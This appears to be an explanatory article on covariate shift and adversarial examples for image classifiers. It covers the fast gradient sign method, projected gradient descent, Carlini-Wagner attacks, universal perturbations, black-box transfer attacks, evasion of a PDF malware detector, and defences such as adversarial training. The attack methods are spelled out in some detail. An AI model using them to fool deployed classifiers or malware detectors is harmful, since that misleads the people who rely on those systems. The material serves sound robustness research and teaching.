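# Adversarial Examples and Covariate Shift: Why Neural Networks Fail Outside Their Training Distribution

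## What covariate shift and adversarial examples are

Covariate shift and adversarial examples are two conditions under which a neural network that is accurate on ordinary test data makes many errors. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves their correct labels the same. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs may be given cartoons of them. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, usually so slightly that people see no difference. The term "covariate shift" goes back to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The term "adversarial example" dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes to test images could make networks misclassify them consistently, as Goodfellow (2018) recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. In *Solving adversarial examples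 requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still judge networks to be far less robust than human vision. Whether the two failures have the same cause is an open question.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. When the input is an image, a neural network receives it as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network returns a probability for each class, and these add up to one.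 Its answer is the class with the highest probability.

Training a neural network means setting its parameters, the many adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. This requires a measure of error, called the loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

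The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can vary. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases slightly. A training program computes the gradient with respect to the parameters on a batch of examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The gradient is also the attacker's main tool, but the attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes it with respect to the pixels. It then gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the network's answer worse.

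### What a test score measures

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a network's training examples come. Standard theory assumes that training and test examples are all independent draws from this distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Under that assumption, the average loss on fresh examples is a good estimate of the risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution. For example, if a classifier's true error rate is 5%, a test on 10,000 images will usually give a figure within half a percentage point of that.

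The estimate holds for the training distribution and for no other. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk under a deployment distribution Q, the distribution of the inputs a network meets in use, as the risk under the training distribution P plus a price for the change:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(P→Q)

An ordinary test does not bound the last term. The average error weights each input by its probability, so a region with a total probability of one in a million can add at most one in a million to the error rate, even if the classifier is wrong on every input there. Where the training distribution has zero probability, the training data do not directly constrain the classifier's answers. Zhao remarks that without assumptions relating P to Q, a predictor can be perfect on everything it was trained for and arbitrary everywhere else. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives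 an extreme case in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, where the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. Unlabelled inputs would not reveal the change.

Ordinary pictures can also cause milder failures. Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag and gave the picture to a state-of-the-art vision system, which returned a single tag, "material". Goodfellow's family could tell it was fruit, and apple was their top guess, though they were not certain. Research datasets contain mostly clean, typical views of their subjects, while people with phones take stranger pictures.

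### Covariate, label and concept shift

A useful theory must specify what stays fixed when the distribution changes. The joint distribution of an input x and its correct label y splits into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution and "covariate shift" for when p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Amos Storkey's chapter in that book gives the example of predicting whether a person will have lung cancer in five years from their current smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but, leaving confounding factors aside, does not change the risk for someone with given habits.

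In label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. The usual example is diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. During an epidemic, more people have the disease, but its symptoms are the same as before. A cough is then stronger evidence of the disease, so p(y|x) has changed, which violates the covariate-shift assumption that it stays fixed. In concept shift, the meaning of the labels themselves changes. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with soft drinks in the United States, where the correct name for the same drink depends on the region.

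Choosing among these descriptions requires knowing where the data came from. Zhao says the most common mistake is naming a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. Dive into Deep Learning gives a first-hand account of advising a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had trouble getting blood from healthy older men, so it used samples from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, since they differed not only in the disease but also in age, hormone levels, physical activity, diet and drinking. Real patients would not differ in this way. The advisers expected extreme covariate shift and thought conventional methods were unlikely to correct it. The book reports that the company wasted a large sum of money.

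In object recognition, most clear pictures have one correct label, whatever the country or camera, so p(y|x) is close to 0 or 1 and can change little. Covariate shift therefore fits cases where a vision system is used with a new camera or in a new season. Changes like these, which nobody designed to fool the model, are called natural shifts.

### A worked example

Suppose a network classifies two types of input, A and B, such as daylight and night-time photographs. After training, the proportion of each type changes, but the pictures and correct labels within each type stay the same.

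| Type | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error rate | Contribution to error in training | Contribution to error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 2% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 30% | 3.0% | 21.0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 4.8% | 21.6% |

The error rate rises from 4.8% to 21.6% even though the model has not changed. Only the proportions of the groups have changed, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift. It is also a covariate shift as long as the correct label for each picture stays the same.

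Covariate shift harms a model only through errors the model already had, and in practice every model has some. As Storkey explains in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, a model with the correct p(y|x) for every input loses nothing when p(x) changes, because the right prediction for an input does not depend on how common that input is.

An ordinary test can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. Suppose a second network errs on 5% of type A and 10% of type B. Its error rate is 5.5% on the training distribution, slightly worse than the first network's 4.8%, but 8.5% in deployment, where the first network's is 21.6%. Someone who knew the deployment shares in advance could correct the comparison with importance weights, counting each B example seven times and each A example a third of a time. If the training and test data contained no B examples, this correction would be impossible,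 and the test would not measure either network's error on B.

### Adversarial examples

Here the starting point is a single input x that has a correct class c*. In the definition that Salvatore and colleagues use, an attacker looks for a change δ, a list of numbers to add to the pixels, such that

argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The expression on the left means that the network gives its highest probability to a wrong class once δ has been added. The expression on the right means that the size of δ, measured by some norm, stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. If the network originally classified x correctly, δ has changed its prediction. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong class, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog.

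Definitions of adversarial examples differ in what counts as an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions, in which the network errs if its prediction on the altered input differs from itsprediction on the original input x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of the altered input. All three agree when the network was right about x and the alteration doesn't change the true label. Otherwise they can disagree. The third seems closest to what people mean by a mistake, but it is usually impossible to measure because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, nobody has labelled the altered inputs.

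Researchers therefore give every input within the budget the same label as x. This is safe only if the budget is small enough. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) shows how it can fail, using a toy example with one class at the point 0 on a line and the other at the point ε. A change of size ε can move an input from one class to the other, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct at both points, but the copied label counts its second answer as an error.

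A small budget therefore serves mainly to ensure that we know the right answer, and invisibility is a by-product. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the alteration. The apple in the mesh bag qualifies because Goodfellow looked for a setting that would fool the model. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, or had to produce an answer that differs from human judgement, nobody could make one for a human, even in principle. Both sources are right about the concept, but most experiments use the narrow definition, which limits the norm of the change, because a program can score it automatically. Goodfellow calls that version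 a toy game that is good for basic research but a poor model of real security problems, where an attacker doesn't have to keep ε small.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm turns the list of numbers δ into a single size, and different norms permit different alterations. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number. A budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) gives 0.5 as the usual L2 budget for the same images. An attacker can use it all on one colour value, moving it by half the full range, or spread it over all 3,072 values, moving each by a little over 2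 steps. Carlini and Wagner also attack networks under L0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each has changed.

The budgets allow different changes. A change that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 values has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A network that resists changes under one norm may be vulnerable to changes under another, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

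Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches what people see, and they leave the search for a better measure to others. Goodfellow gives an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a digit legible but has an L2 length of 4.8, while the dataset contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart. By L2, then, a noisy copy of that 4 is farther from the original than the 9 is. L-infinity ranks them correctly, with the noise at 0.3 and the nearest pair of different digits at 0.76 (Goodfellow left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). This supports using L-infinity to judge whether an altered image should keep its original label, but it doesn't show that human vision works by that measure.

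### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The gap between them can be very large. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%, which means that every test image the network classified correctly could be misclassified after a change of at most 8 brightness steps.

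Nobody can try all the changes in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so experimenters run a set of strong attacks and count an input as robustly classified if every attack fails on it. The resulting figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because adding a better attack can lower it but never raise it. Clean accuracy doesn't have this bias, since testing on more images makes the estimate more precise and can move it in either direction.

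Robust accuracy is also only partly a worst-case measure, because it takes the worst change to each image but still samples the images at random, as Goodfellow (2019) observes in *A Research Agenda*. An attacker who can choose the image doesn't need to alter it. If a classifier has a 2% error rate, an attacker who tries ordinary test images will find a misclassified one after about 50 tries on average, and can then send it repeatedly. Over 10,000 attempts in total, the error rate is about 99.5%.

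### How the two notions relate

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Adversarial examples fit this definition if we treat people's labels as correct and people give an altered image the same label as the original. Goodfellow describes the attack in these terms. The attacker draws an ordinary example from the data distribution and modifies it within set limits to raise the model's loss. This produces a new distribution of inputs, close to the old one but chosen to be as bad as possible for the model. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) also classes adversarial perturbations as covariate shifts, distinguished by malicious intent.

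A more important difference than intent is that a natural shift does not depend on the classifier. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the new images are the same whichever network reads them, and in the worked example the deployment mix would be 30% A and 70% B for any model. An attacker produces an adversarial distribution by searching against a particular model, and can search again when the model changes. The usual remedy for covariate shift is to train on data from the new distribution. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that this falls short against an attacker, who then finds another shift that defeats the retrained model. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) says more bluntly that common techniques for covariate shift do not help. Adversarial examples are not entirely specific to one model, however, since an example made for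 one network often fools another, which is known as transfer.

In the worked example, the error rate could not exceed 30%, whatever the shares of A and B, because the pictures within each type remained a fair sample. An attacker can exceed that limit by picking only inputs on which the model fails. A low error rate on every recognisable type of input therefore keeps the overall error rate low when the mix of types changes, but doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for failures within a type.

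Calling an attack a covariate shift doesn't settle whether adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution, in the sense of being improbable or impossible under it. A distribution can shift towards inputs that were merely rare, and some researchers build adversarial examples that stay among the probable images. The term also doesn't explain why the network fails on them.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that question. Researchers attack networks and try to defend them, prove theorems about simplified models, alter training data to find out which patterns networks learn, and measure how networks represent classes internally. They also use benchmarks of naturally shifted images to measure how far accuracy falls without an attacker, and run experiments to see whether images that fool networks also mislead people. Records of deployed systems show which failures have happened in use.

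## How small changes that flip a prediction are found

An attacker can look for the smallest change that causes an error, or limit the size of the change and look for the one within that limit that raises the loss most.

### The first searches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign a chosen wrong class l to an image x:

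minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

An optimiser cannot work with the condition f(x + r) = l because the predicted class changes in jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). Lowering the loss pushes the image towards class l, while the term c‖r‖ keeps it close to the original. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still made the network predict l. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients.

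The search found a small change that flipped the prediction for every image the researchers tried. They had expected a network that does well on test images to tolerate such changes, since a tiny alteration cannot turn one kind of object into another. AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet, classified a random selection of altered pictures as ostriches. The average change, measured as a root mean square over the pixels, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

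The direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST digits, random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet 51% of the classifications were still correct. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy down to 0%.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether the errors were specific to one network. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the examples made for the first, against 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they scaled up the same changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. Since the two networks had no training images in common, the shared errors cannot come from memorising a particular sample.

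Biggio, Corona and colleagues developed a similar method in computer security, described in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Their main target was a malicious-PDF detector that counts keywords in each file's structure. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they added keywords, up to a set limit, by following the gradient towards the harmless class. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first attack on deep image classifiers. This is compatible with the work of Biggio and colleagues, because the neural networks they attacked had a single hidden layer.

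### One step along the gradient

The search with L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a much faster method from the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so its score for x is w·x plus a constant. Adding a change δ raises the score by w·δ. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε:

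δ = ε · sign(w)

Each input then adds ε times the size of its weight to the score. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. This rise grows in proportion to n, even though the limit ε on each input stays the same.

For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each input by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this turns 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one. If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The score then typically moves by about 0.015, which is 388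 times less and would lower 95% confidence only to 94.9%.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that most are nearly so, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. If J is the loss, its gradient with respect to the pixels plays the part of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation per image. The formula gives the exact worst case for a linear two-class model and an approximation for a deep network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a change that leaves digits legible to people, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one neural network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

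The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified the original correctly but classified the altered copy as a gibbon. Each pixel value changed by at most ε = 0.007, which after GoogLeNet's rescaling of the pixels corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method to study where the errors lie. They varied ε along the direction of the gradient sign and found long unbroken stretches of misclassified inputs, so an attacker who has the right direction doesn't need to hit a precise point. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might be scattered like the rational numbers among the reals, extremely improbable but close to every image.

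### Projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the program computed it. If the loss curves within the budget, one large step can miss the worst change. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard attack. For an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

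1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget by moving any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

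In symbols, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where L is the loss and Π is the projection. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shortens the whole change to length ε whenever it has become longer.

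The loss of a network can have many separate peaks within the budget, and a climb from one starting point reaches only one of them. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The peaks were far apart, and the changes that led to them were nearly at right angles to each other, but their heights were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much higher peaks. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that such methods fail to reach.

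Attacks that take more steps can flip more predictions. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy under the same budget of 8/255 was 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

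### The smallest change

With a fixed budget, an attacker learns whether an error exists within a certain distance, but not how near the closest one is. Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-distance problem and improved the penalty. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the network is from choosing the target class t:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

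The Z values, or logits, are the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. If "dog" has a logit of 8, the target "airplane" has 3 and every other class is lower, f is 5. It falls to zero when the logit for "airplane" equals the highest of the others. With κ = 0, f then stops falling, and the search can only reduce the size of the change. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other by κ, which gives a more confident error.

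The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The search leaves the image unchanged if c is too small, and changes it more than necessary to reach the target class if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find a value near the smallest that works. They also write each new pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, this keeps the pixel within the permitted range of 0 to 1 without clipping.

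Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which Szegedy and colleagues had used. Its slope is close to zero at the original image, where the network is confident, and about half a million times steeper near the adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large to finish it well. Logits change almost linearly along the way, so an f based on logits can use one constant for the whole search.

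Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried, for any target class. Its L2 and L0 versions made changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks did. On an ImageNet network, the L-infinity version could give an image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, aimed at random target classes on the same network, succeeded 2% of the time.

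Restarts also help searches for the smallest change, which can stop at a poor solution. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) starts each new run at a random point whose distance from the original input is half the size of the smallest change found so far.

### Attacks without the weights

All these methods need the network's parameters to compute its gradient. An attacker who lacks them can make an adversarial example for another network and hope it transfers to the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made for one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

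But those changes were fairly large, with a root mean square of about 23 brightness steps, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2, the examples still fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) likewise reports that minimal changes transfer much less between ImageNet networks than earlier work on MNIST had suggested. Transfer rates therefore mean little without the size of the change, as in the experiment with the two halves of MNIST.

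Making a second network give a particular wrong answer is harder. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made on a single network almost never led another network to give the target label. They had more success when they searched for one change that moved several networks towards the target at once. A change that works on several different designs is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. Some of these examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, even though the researchers didn't know its model or training data and its labels differed from ImageNet's.

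An attacker who can query the target can use its answers as labels to train a substitute. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files labelled by the PDF detector, and attacks developed on these substitutes worked nearly as well against the detector as attacks made with full knowledge of it. Liu and colleagues report that other researchers later used this approach in experiments against services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

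If the service returns probabilities, an attacker can also use queries to estimate the gradient. The attacker tries one pixel value slightly above and slightly below its original setting, then divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two settings to get the slope for that value. Doing this for all 150,528 inputs of the image in the earlier example takes 301,056 queries for a single gradient, so practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels together in random patterns. Attacking a model with hidden parameters requires more queries, but hiding them doesn't remove the model's errors.

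It is less clear why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different networks all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so changing an input in one direction causes errors in all of them. When they tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network, the two predicted the same wrong class in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. However, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost at right angles to each other, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared direction, although the boundaries between the networks' classes lined up well. These findings can both hold if each network has many directions that cause errors, as the widely separated peaks found by Mądry and colleagues suggest, and an attack on one network finds some that also work on others. A later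 explanation, based on experiments with altered training data, attributes transfer to features that the networks share.

### One pattern for most images

In a linear model, the best change is ε · sign(w) whatever the image, so the same pattern would push every image in the same direction. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that deep networks also have such patterns, which people can barely see.

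The program starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of images one by one. If adding v changes the network's label for an image, the program moves on. Otherwise, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image with v added across the nearest class boundary, adds this change to v, and projects v back within the size limit. It makes several passes through the set until v changes the label on a large enough share of the images.

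The researchers built patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness steps, and tested them on 50,000 other images. On each of six networks, a single pattern changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test images. These figures count every changed label, including those on images the network had already misclassified. A pattern built for GoogLeNet from 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels.

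The patterns also worked on other networks. One made for the network VGG-19 changed the labels of between 53.6% and 73.5% of images on the five other networks, even though neither those images nor those networks had been used to make it. The altered images mostly ended up in a few dominant classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the input space. When they reordered the images used to make the pattern, the program produced a different pattern that was nearly at right angles to the first and also worked. A purely linear account predicts one best pattern for a given pair of classes, so the networks must have more harmful directions than it describes.

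### What an attack measures

A successful attack proves that the network misclassifies the altured image, since anyone can run the network on it and check, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first seemed far more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the gradient was almost zero, which stopped the search after a few steps. When they added a term that drew each malicious file towards known harmless ones, many of the stalled attacks succeeded.

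Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of projected gradient descent attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model. Networks with substantially different robust accuracies showed similar rises in loss and similar agreement between successive gradients, but they differed in how many steps it took to change the predicted label. A smooth rise in loss is therefore a poor indicator of robustness. The study covers one small network design and one simple dataset, so larger networks may behave differently.

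These measurements don't show how likely such an error is without an attacker. An attacker selects inputs because they cause errors, so an attack can succeed 100% of the time even if such errors almost never occur by chance. Szegedy and colleagues left open how often they occur, although their noise tests provide part of the answer. On the MNIST networks, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error rate only from about 2.1% to 2.7%. But new cameras and bad weather alter images differently than random noise does, so their effect can only be measured by testing on such images.

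A successful attack on a trained network also doesn't reveal whether training caused the weakness, because even untrained networks have these errors. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, for image networks with random weights, a single gradient step flips the output with a probability of at least 95% under mild conditions. For typical inputs, the step's length relative to the input is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the input dimension. Because these networks are untrained, their errors cannot come from a flaw in a training set, though trained networks may have further weaknesses of their own.

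## Experiments in training networks to resist small changes

Attempts to defend networks against adversarial examples also test explanations of what causes them. If compressing an image before classifying it removed the errors, they would depend on fine detail that compression discards. If a network of the same design made far fewer errors after a different kind of training, the design alone could not be the cause. But a defence provides this evidence only if it removes the errors, and most early defences just made them harder to find.

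### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried adding adversarial examples made with their one-step method to the training images. Mądry and colleagues turned this idea into a precise objective by replacing the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted change can produce:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training distribution, and S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding the parameters that keep that raised loss lowest on average. For example, an image might have a loss of 0.1 under one setting of the parameters, which an attacker can raise to 6. Under another setting it might have a loss of 0.4, which an attacker can raise only to 1.2. Ordinary training would select the first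 setting, and adversarial training would select the second.

For each batch, the training program runs projected gradient descent against the current network to alter the images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. Each adjustment changes the network, so the next batch needs a new attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2 brightness levels each and limited the total change to 8 levels, so each update took eight gradient computations instead of one.

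Lowering the loss at one bad input doesn't necessarily lower the worst-case loss, since another input may then become the worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that it does for a small enough adjustment to the network, provided the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

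On MNIST, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel, the adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack, while ordinary training gave 95.2% on clean images. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 86.0% of adversarial examples made for an ordinarily trained copy, but only 64.2% of those made for a second adversarially trained copy. So adversarial training had removed most of the weaknesses that transfer from ordinary networks, but the two adversarially trained copies still shared others.

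The method works only with a strong enough attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at these budgets, the networks learned to classify that narrow set of altered images but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Very small networks, which could learn MNIST by ordinary training, gave the same answer for every image when trained against the strong attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that a simple boundary may separate the training images of two classes, but a boundary that also stays outside a box around every image has to bend much more, and a small network cannot represent it.

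### Defences that hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all supposed to withstand an attacker who knows the network's parameters. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the network still made errors but an attacker could no longer find them by following the gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while keeping changes to the input within the limits the designers had set. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. Under attack, the network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant kept 15% with changes limited to about half the size.

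Some of the broken defences had been built to test explanations of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed these examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, so Buckman and colleagues tried to break the linearity with "thermometer encoding", which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change of colour usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. Buckman and colleagues reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, against an attack they had designed for the code. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real code but replaced each jump with a gradual ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. Combining the code with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy, but the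 new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the code. Encoding the input in steps was therefore not enough to protect the network, but this does not refute the linear explanation, because the layers after the code may have been as linear as before.

Song and colleagues based their defence, PixelDefend, on the idea that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions of the input space. It uses a model of image probability to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an attack by Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9%. A similar defence for MNIST, Defense-GAN, replaces the input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence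 finds the closest image only approximately, which happened to protect it, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. These results count against the view that all adversarial examples are improbable images, at least as far as such models can measure probability.

Randomly changing the input also failed as a defense. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random, and thought it was computationally impossible to attack many random settings at once. Athalye and colleagues did so by averaging the gradient over random settings at each step. Accuracy under attack fell to 0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported. Attacks also defeated JPEG compression and cropping, so the errors don't depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values.

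### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Each of these defences had passed a test against existing attacks. Athalye and colleagues concluded that designers must also try adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They also list signs that a gradient has become useless. For example, random guessing may find errors that the gradient attack misses, or examples transferred from another network may work better than a direct attack. An attack with no limit on the size of the change may also fail on some pictures, even though it could replace the whole picture.

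An adaptive attack takes skill and effort, and designers have little incentive to break their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test that combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with a large step, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the point with the highest loss so far. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes without using the gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

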